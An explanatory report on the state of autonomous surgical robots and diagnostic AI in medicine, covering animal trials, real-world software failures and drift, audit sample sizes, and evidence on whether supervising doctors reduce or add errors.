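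The removal is also only one part of the operation. In a patient, surgeons would have to open the abdomen, clear fat from the kidney and clamp its blood vessels before the robot could start. Afterwards they would have to repair the kidney and restore its blood supply.

### Stitching bowel in live pigs

STAR, the robot that stitches bowel, uses the older approach, in which engineers write the rules. In its first operations on live animals, the bowel lay outside the body, where clamps could hold it steady. Saeidi and colleagues then had the robot operate inside the abdomens of four pigs, with its instruments passing through small ports.

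A camera tracks fluorescent markers on the corners of the bowel, and a neural network detects when the bowel stops moving between breaths. During a pause, the robot takes a 3D image and proposes two stitching plans. Both space the stitches about 3 mm apart, and one adds extra stitches at the corners. The operator chooses one. After each stitch, the robot checks the markers again, and if any has moved by more than 3 mm, it asks the operator to approve a new plan.

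People did much of the work. A surgeon found and cut a loop of bowel and hung the two ends in position with temporary stitches. An assistant cleared away loose thread. The operator adjusted the robot's starting position and approved every firing of the needle. The procedure took about four hours, including about one hour of stitching by the robot.

The robot placed 86 stitches in the four pigs, and the operator had to correct its position for 29 of them. The table compares these operations with a surgeon's work on one other pig, and with earlier tests on artificial bowel that moved to imitate breathing.

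| Test | Corrections per stitch | Minutes to join the bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial bowel, STAR (5 tests) | 0.17 | 55 |
| Artificial bowel, surgeons with hand-held instruments (4 tests) | 1.03 | 51 |
| Artificial bowel, surgeons with da Vinci (4 tests) | 0.44 | 32 |
| Live pigs, STAR (4 pigs) | 0.34 | 62 |
| Live pig, surgeon with hand-held instruments (1 pig) | 0.43 | 26 |

STAR needed twice as many corrections per stitch in live pigs as on artificial bowel. Saeidi and colleagues attribute this to problems that did not arise with the artificial bowel, such as swollen tissue that would not fit in the stitching tool and gas leaking from the abdomen. For safety, they had also given the robot less freedom in the pigs by requiring approval before each firing of the needle. Even without planning and supervision, which took about 19 of the 62 minutes, the robot would have been slower than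 the surgeon.

Over a week of recovery, the pigs' bowels healed about as well as the bowel of the one pig the surgeon had stitched. This is encouraging, but a comparison with one pig can't show that the robot is as safe as a surgeon.

Saeidi and colleagues also say that STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026 that still calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example, repeats this claim alongside the results from the four pigs. The comparison comes from the artificial bowel, though, and the result depends on the measure. STAR's spacing varied by 26% of its average, and the da Vinci surgeons' by 41%. But the surgeons placed their stitches closer together, so the same variation in millimetres is a larger percentage of their average. In millimetres, their spacing varied less than STAR's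 (0.65 compared with 0.80).

### Robots that help while a surgeon operates

Other teams have given the robot smaller jobs. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that its system had performed three tasks in a live animal: holding tissue out of the way, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. The control program had learned by trial and error in a simulator and then worked on the real robot without further training, using only images from the surgeon's camera.

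The Hong Kong team describes the robot as a possible "third hand" for the surgeon, who would still perform the operation. These tasks are good candidates for automation because a surgeon can usually see at once whether the robot has done them properly. Clipping is the riskiest of the three because a clip on the wrong vessel can cut off the blood supply to healthy tissue. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or failures.

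Steering the camera is an even more limited job. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. Unlike AESOP, the camera arm from 1993, this robot uses the video to determine where the surgeon needs to look. A poor choice could briefly leave the surgeon unable to see, but the robot has no blade or needle that could injure the patient directly.

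### A rabbit's appendix in 15 to 34 seconds

In September 2026, a team in Seoul reported that a robot controlled by a program trained on surgeons' movements had cut through living tissue with an electric current. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) write in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that, to their knowledge, this was the first learned control program to do so.

The team wanted to learn from ordinary keyhole surgery, which surgeons mostly perform with hand-held instruments (about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations in a US sample from 2012 to 2019). Nobody normally records how these instruments move, so the team built a small sensor that clips onto the shaft. A surgeon wearing no special equipment then recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits, totalling 135 minutes. Most were rehearsals with the electric current off, and each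 rabbit's appendix was cut only once.

The researchers first compared 31 versions of the control program in a simulator, using an earlier set of recordings from dead rabbits. Each instrument has to pivot at the port where it enters the body, because straying too far from this point could tear the abdominal wall. The versions that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements were often the least safe. When the researchers retrained more of the network that processes the images, the program's prediction error fell by about 7%, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strayed too far rose from 6% to 69%. A developer who reported only how closely a robot imitates surgeons could therefore make a dangerous version look like an improvement.

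The team then retrained the chosen version on the live-rabbit recordings and tested it on four more rabbits. In each one, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed over control. The robot's task was to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring up the cutting instrument and cut. It succeeded in three of the four rabbits, taking 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. The surgeon did not touch the instruments while the robot worked but could take back control at any moment.

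In the fourth rabbit, one of the robot's arms started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the control program could move it. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible complications.

The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot when to move from one phase to the next. The robot was meant to recognise the phases from the video, but its identification of the phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time in the live operations. It could make the right movements once told what to do, but could not reliably determine which phase the operation had reached. Yee and colleagues say they do not claim full autonomy.

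Other safeguards limited what the robot could do. The current could come on only if the program issued the command twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed and a person had enabled the current. The robot would have stopped if its instruments had strayed 5 mm from their pivot points, but they never strayed more than 0.84 mm while the program was in control. These are good results, but they come from about 66 seconds of surgery, all on one day.

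### Has a robot operated on a patient's soft tissue by itself?

Robots can already perform parts of some operations by themselves, in a narrow sense. Kilmer and colleagues trace autonomous surgery back to PROBOT, a prostate robot from 1991. AquaBeam also removes prostate tissue, but it follows a map of the tissue that the surgeon has chosen in advance. ARTAS comes closer to adapting by itself. Its maker says that it tracks individual hair follicles and adjusts when the patient moves, though it works on the surface of the scalp rather than inside the body.

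Robots like STAR and SRT-H adapt their movements as the tissue changes, but no published study reports one operating by itself on soft tissue inside a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. In September 2026, Kilmer and colleagues still described autonomous robotic surgery as largely confined to academic research.

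Humanoid robots have not changed this. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanoid removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a surgeon controlled it remotely throughout, as with da Vinci. When the robot traced a circle 80 mm across, its instrument strayed from the path by about 10 mm, whereas surgical robots in hospitals are accurate to about 1 mm. Its advantage is that it can hold ordinary surgical instruments and fit into an ordinary operating room.

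ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, has launched a programme called Autonomous Interventions and Robotics to speed up the development of autonomous surgical robots, according to Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*. The agency also helped fund the kidney tumour robot. The workshop's more cautious conclusion was that autonomy in medicine would arrive gradually and in layers, with people remaining at the centre.

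Proving that such a robot is safe will take far more operations than anyone has attempted. To be 95% confident that a robot causes serious harm in fewer than one operation in 100, researchers would need to see it complete about 300 operations without causing serious harm in any of them. SRT-H has completed part of eight operations, on organs outside the body, and the Seoul robot has completed part of three operations, in rabbits. A major change to the software could also mean that researchers have to start counting again, because the new version might fail in ways that the old one did not.

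## What goes wrong when nobody checks each result?

Some failures become more dangerous when no clinician reviews each case. A fault in widely used software can affect patients at thousands of clinics before anyone notices. Software can also become less accurate when a hospital replaces its equipment, work poorly for patients who were rare in its training data, or give a correct answer that misses the patient's real problem. Doctors make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the care patients would otherwise get.

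### The same error at every clinic

Between July 2022 and July 2024, a program that processes recordings from portable heart monitors failed to send some abnormal rhythms to the technicians who should have reviewed them. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be life-threatening, among the missed events. The agency knows of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), a single copy of the software served 41,282 customers, and one of its analysis steps was switched off.

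This was an assistive system, and the technicians were still doing their job of reviewing the events that reached them, but they had little way of knowing that others were missing. The fault affected customers across the United States for two years, whereas a careless technician would have harmed only some of the patients at one centre.

Running a second company's program may not catch such errors, because different systems can fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven general-purpose AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed the same 11. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer, and none of the failed answers came with a warning that the system was unsure. These systems are not certified medical devices, and programs built for a single task may have less in common. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection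 Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that seven commercial products, tested on more than 5,000 chest X-rays from one British centre, varied substantially in both sensitivity and false alarms.

A human reader may be a better second opinion than another program. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* was a small pilot study with ten cancers. Most of the human readers got four of the cancers wrong, the software did poorly on two, and only one cancer was in both groups.

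Using one program everywhere also has advantages. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mainly about hiring, warns against judging this by a quick analogy with farming, where a single crop can fail all at once. In medicine, a shared error is at least easier to correct. Philips, whose subsidiary makes the heart-monitoring program, offered to reprocess the affected patients' old recordings. Nobody could correct two years of scattered mistakes by individual technicians that way. But the offer went out in December 2024, five months after the faulty period ended, and each clinic had to log in and choose which patients to recheck.

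### When equipment and patients change

Drift is a change in a program's accuracy after its release. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports one of the clearest recent measurements of it, from a British test of Google's mammogram software. The researchers had set the software's threshold for calling women back using mammograms from 2016. When they ran it at two London screening services in 2023, without using its results in patients' care, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%.

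The software could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, but its scores had shifted and the old threshold no longer suited them. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines may partly explain the shift. In the older mammograms, the software flagged 10.9% of those from one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those from its predecessor.

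This drift was easy to see because it caused false alarms. If the scores had shifted the other way, the software would have cleared more images, including more that showed cancer, and the staff would have noticed only a lighter workload. A monitoring system such as Vara's ATMON might catch a sudden jump, but a small change would be harder to detect because the mix of women at the London services varied a good deal from week to week.

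The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 imaging programs that it developed itself. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how two of them stopped receiving scans. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, and the hospital's system no longer recognised it. The team noticed because a weekly email showed that the number of runs had dropped to zero. A count like this can show that a program has stopped, but not that it is giving wrong answers. To catch wrong answers, Cook and colleagues rely on people who look at the output, and nobody does this for an autonomous program unless the hospital assigns someone to it.

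Programs can lose accuracy over time, but not all do. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses an often-cited study that found declining accuracy in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. These came from many fields, so the figure does not mean that 91% of medical programs will decline. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested breast cancer models after a software update to an ultrasound scanner. Some models still performed well and others did not, so a hospital can't assume that an update is harmless because another product still works after it.

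### Patients who are rare in the data

A program may be less accurate for people who were rare in its training data, and a good average can hide this. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, and the radiologists were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the software had missed a fracture, and in the other 24 it had reported one that was not there. Radiologists reading the same X-rays would therefore have corrected many of the software's errors. Because the counts include only disagreements, they do not show how accurate the software was overall or whether it does better with other children.

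Even a very large study may not settle whether a program works equally well for everyone. The Google study found no consistent differences by age, ethnicity or deprivation. But only 1,132 of its 115,973 women were of mixed ethnicity, and about 20 of them would have had cancer at the study's overall rate. In this group, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval running from 16 points lower to no difference. The software may be as good as a radiologist for these women or considerably worse, and a single clinic would see too few of them to find out.

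Buyers often can't check whether a device was tested on patients like theirs. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023 and found demographic information for only 31.

### A correct answer that misleads

Software can do its task perfectly and still falsely reassure a patient. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, about one in 30 of the people the software cleared had possible signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration, and the trial did not count these cases against the software's accuracy.

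A developer can design a program to check for more conditions. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* describes UPRETINA, a retinal program that checks for five conditions and had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 94.4% for macular degeneration. But each added check produces more false alarms. If all five checks had a specificity of 94.4% and their errors were independent, about a quarter of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. The program also can't detect a disease that its developer didn't think to include, but a doctor might notice it.

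Errors caused by missing patient history are harder to measure. If a smoker with a worrying cough has a clear chest X-ray, an accuracy study will count "normal" as a success even if the patient needed a CT scan. The nearest thing to a measurement is the Danish study in which software made twice as many critical misses as equally sensitive radiologists. The researchers attributed the gap to the missing history.

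A clear mammogram does not rule out cancer. In the Google study, the software flagged only 25% of the cancers that were later found between screenings. Many of the others may have been invisible on the mammogram or not yet present. A woman with a lump therefore needs more tests even if her mammogram is clear, but software that analyzes only the image has no information about the lump. This is a good reason for Vara's certificate to exclude women with symptoms.

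### How many images would someone have to re-read?

Radiology departments find some of their mistakes through discrepancy audits, which compare one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits become impossible when radiologists stop reporting the images, and suggest re-reading a random sample of the cleared X-rays instead.

In the British silent trial by Storey and colleagues, 0.25% of the cleared X-rays contained a significant finding. Suppose this rate doubles to 0.5% after a hospital changes its equipment. A radiologist who rechecked 400 cleared X-rays would expect to find one miss before the change and two after it, but chance could easily produce either number at either rate. With 3,200 X-rays, the expected numbers are eight and 16, which are far enough apart to help reveal the change.

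The hospital could then investigate if the radiologist finds 13 or more misses. If the true rate were still 0.25%, chance would produce a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the rate had doubled, the audit would detect it about 81% of the time. The standard formula gives about 3,200 images for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power). The audit's percentages differ slightly from these targets because misses come in whole numbers.

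This is a lot of work for a single hospital. In Leiden, ChestLink could clear between 3,450 and 4,600 chest X-rays a year. To detect a doubling within a year, radiologists there would have to re-read at least 70% of the cleared images and would lose most of the time the software had saved. Hospitals could share the work. Across the five British sites, re-reading about one in four of the X-rays cleared in a year would be enough. A much bigger rise, such as fivefold, would show up in a few hundred images.

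Mammograms would need more checks because misses are rarer. In PRAIM, the software missed about one cancer for every 5,800 images it tagged as normal. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 47,000 re-read mammograms, more than the software would clear at a typical PRAIM site in three years. The re-readers would also overlook some cancers, so the real number is higher.

Incident reports cost less than an audit but provide much weaker evidence. Suppose a hospital's software clears 4,000 chest X-rays a year and misses ten significant findings, and staff report one miss in ten. If the miss rate doubled, the hospital would receive two reports a year instead of one, and would need about eight years to gather as much evidence as the audit provides. The one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, but Nash and colleagues note that people rarely report problems with medical devices. The reports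 also come late, because symptoms have to appear first, and then someone has to look up the old X-ray and realise that the software was wrong.

Hospitals nevertheless rely heavily on this kind of evidence. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that current monitoring often consists of informal feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare a human on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They were writing about medical chatbots that refer difficult cases to a doctor, but the comparison fits image-reading software even better, because a patient whose X-ray was wrongly cleared may have no reason to go back to the doctor.

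### Three devices out of 1,357

Even an accurate program may not make patients healthier. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, only three of which tested whether patients did better.

A trial counted as measuring a patient outcome only if its main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, a stroke, a hospital admission, quality of life or the ability to work. Trials that measured sensitivity and specificity instead did not count, however well the researchers ran them, so the 2018 trial of IDx-DR would not qualify.

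Three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, could not open some of those links, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, the true figure would be about 30, or 2% of the devices. The review does not separate autonomous devices from assistive ones, and it has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices are unusually poorly tested. The three devices were counted because researchers measured patient outcomes, whether or not the devices improved them.

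*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies comparing AI with human readers, none of which measured patient outcomes.

A British trial shows why such measurements are needed. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), five NHS trusts used software to pick out chest X-rays for immediate review in some sessions but not in others. Across 93,326 X-rays, the software made no significant difference to the lung cancer pathway, the steps from X-ray to diagnosis and treatment. Reading an X-ray sooner may not help much if the patient then waits just as long for a scan.

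### Injuries reported to the FDA

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) discusses the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi is assistive, because the surgeon holds the instruments and decides where to move them. In the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including reported injuries to at least ten people.

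Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one reported case, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi, denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

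The increase in reports does not establish that the AI caused any injury. The FDA does not confirm the reports and sometimes receives several about one incident. Surgeons may also have used TruDi more often after 2021. To judge the device, one would need to know how many operations it guided and how often the same injuries happen in sinus surgery without it.

The other devices in the investigation also leave decisions to people. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps staff analyse prenatal scans, mislabelled parts of the fetus, but it mentioned no harm. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed.

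Recalls are better evidence because they allow a comparison with other devices. Researchers linked 60 AI devices, about 6% of those they examined, to 182 recalls. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall may just mean the company has to correct the software, but the early timing suggests some problems appeared only once hospitals were using the devices.

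### How often do people get it wrong?

Surgeons have measurable failure rates too. Kilmer and colleagues report that 5.5% of kidney tumour operations leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. A robot that did so in 3% of operations would still harm some patients, but fewer than surgeons do.

Radiologists also miss cases of bleeding inside the skull. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations, with 176 confirmed cases. The first radiologist missed at least 24 of these, or about one in seven. A second radiologist caught 16 of the 24, and at least one of the three programs flagged the other eight. The first radiologist may have missed more, because nobody rechecked the examinations that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative.

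In the Google study, the first human reader flagged 43.7% of the women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months, and the software flagged 54.1%. Both figures look low because the diagnoses include cancers that became visible only later. The software also raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.3% compared with 95.2% for the reader.

The researchers then simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the software. The new arrangement found 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, but it missed 40 that they had found, 35 of which were high-risk. A screening programme that made this change would find many more cancers overall, but it would give a clear result to some women whose cancers two human readers would have caught.

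## Does a supervising doctor make the machine safer?

A supervising doctor makes a machine safer only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce by overruling it when it is right. In recent experiments, doctors with AI usually did better than doctors without it, but often no better than the AI alone. Supervision is also harder when there is little time to react. A surgeon watching a moving robot may have less than a second, while a radiologist can look at an X-ray for as long as it takes.

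### What a person can add

A doctor may know things about a patient that the software does not. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, the physician Andrew Parsons describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy but can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Software that read only their biopsies would have no basis for recommending different care.

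People and software also make different mistakes, so a person may catch some of the software's. And a person can refuse to go ahead for a reason nobody foresaw. Retinal software rejects a blurred photograph because its developers wrote a check for blur, but a nurse might notice that the photograph is of the wrong patient.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) measured how often a second reader catches errors. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer, after a first reading by either a commercial program or another radiologist. Counting each breast separately, the radiologists made 1,760 second readings, in which they corrected 213 errors and introduced 68.

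The odds that radiologists would correct an error were about twice as high when the software had made it. This is encouraging, but many of the software's errors were false alarms about harmless calcium deposits, which are often easy for a radiologist to recognise. One of the researchers works for the software's maker.

### Following the machine into error

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment should have overruled it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail the best-known medical experiment on this bias, from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

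| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those from software used in hospitals, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists have automation bias, but a poor guide to how often it harms patients.

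Later studies have found smaller effects, at least among experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the software had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

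A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the machine may have reached it independently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they were also wrong without the AI, so they went from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one only 12 times. Across the whole trial, pathologists improved with the AI in 9.1% of readings and got worse in 0.6%.

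*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

Training may not be enough to stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice on three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received normal advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

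For software that clears normal images, the more worrying error is failing to mark an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without its help to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of software errors, but it suggests that radiologists who re-read images the software has called normal may be least reliable when it has missed a cancer.

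Errors in real screening are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. At the rate in the German PRAIM study, someone checking 100 mammograms a day that the software had tagged as normal would find a cancer about once every 58 working days. A more accurate machine may make this problem worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters using a high-quality AI read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

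It is hard to tell from hospital records whether a doctor checked a result or just signed it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as they used software to look for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped questioning it.

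The hospital system also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the software's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts rejected the software's findings about 19% of the time, and so did those who did it for 45%. A radiologist who ignores an alert may still have read the scan carefully, so even this record is not enough to tell who was checking.

### Overruling a machine that was right

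Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. People mostly kept their first answer when the AI contradicted it. They accepted the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. This looks like the opposite of automation bias. The order of events may explain some of the difference, because someone who has already given an answer may defend it, while someone who sees the machine's answer first may start from that.

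*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. An AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one common measure, but seeing its output did not raise their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight.

Overruling the machine can have both benefits and drawbacks. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 British women to test replacing the second of two human readers with Google's software. Pairs of human readers settled disagreements between the software and the first reader and, at one of the two screening centres, also reviewed all remaining cases flagged for recall. Their review would have spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer from being recalled.

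But the pairs also overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly recalled. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening, three years later. The human readers often had reason to doubt the software, because it had not marked the right place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was known.

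Earlier mammograms sometimes misled the readers too. The readers had them for 70 of the 93 women, and said they had affected the decision in about two-thirds of those cases. A slow-growing cancer may look harmless because it has barely changed in three years.

### AI alone, doctors alone, and both together

The newest experiments give little sign that doctors using AI do better than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, found no significant difference between doctors with an AI assistant and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in the doctors' favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the doctors could have been considerably better or worse. *RareLens*, a July 2026 study of rare diseases, found that its AI model substantially improved doctors' performance,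 but they still did worse than the model alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised trial from this year, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

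A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that the result of combining a human with an AI depends on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives its results in standard deviations, where a positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
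| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

Adding a person therefore tends to help when the person is more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI is more accurate. This means supervision may be a poor safeguard for the tasks hospitals are most likely to let a machine do alone, because the machine is already very accurate at them.

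But most of these medical experiments take away some of the doctor's advantages. A written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas a real doctor has to get them from a patient who may be confused or embarrassed, or may not realise what matters. The AI's lead could shrink in a real clinic, though the simulated consultations suggest it might not disappear.

Strong evidence shows that radiologists do better at breast screening with software than without it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. They also read 44% fewer images. The trial had no group in which software read the mammograms alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

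### When does a human check reduce errors?

Suppose a program gives one of two answers, "disease" or "no disease", and a doctor reviews every result and has the final say. The doctor reduces the number of errors if they correct more wrong results than they overturn correct ones. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct results that the doctor wrongly overturns. The check helps if:

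*c* × *m* > *w* × (1 − *m*)

The same condition follows from Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of people who receive AI advice. The table shows three hypothetical examples, each with 1,000 results. The doctor corrects 60% of the machine's errors in all three.

| Machine's errors | Share of correct results the doctor overturns | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
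| 50 | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 2% | 6 | 20 | 24 |

A doctor who overturns 2% of correct results reduces the number of errors if the machine makes 50, but more than doubles it if the machine makes ten. The better machine leaves the doctor fewer errors to correct and more correct results that could be wrongly overturned. With that machine, the doctor would help only by overturning no more than about 0.6% of correct results.

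In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the first reading was wrong about 25% of the time. The second readers corrected 48% of those errors and overturned 5% of the correct readings, so they improved accuracy overall. At the same rates, they would introduce more errors than they corrected if the first reader's error rate fell below about 10%. In practice the rates would probably change, because a better machine's remaining errors might be harder to notice and the readers might overrule it less often.

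In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people with the final say corrected an AI error in about 10% of all cases and rejected a correct AI answer in about 14%. On average, their final answers were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, but still more accurate than those of people working without AI.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad, which makes little sense in cancer screening. The PRAIM radiologists who read the images tagged as normal added more errors than they corrected, because they called back about 94 women without cancer for every cancer they found. Their check is still worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies that many unnecessary recalls and the time spent reading.

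A hospital can use this difference to decide what a supervisor may overturn. For example, it could let one doctor order more tests for a patient the software has cleared, but require two doctors to dismiss a suspected cancer. Supervisors would then cause more false alarms, but would be less able to overrule the software's most valuable findings.

### Did doctors lose their skill after working with AI?

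A supervisor has to stay good at the task to notice the machine's errors. A 2025 Polish study suggested that working with AI may weaken this ability. The study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

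The study was not randomised, so something other than lost skill might explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

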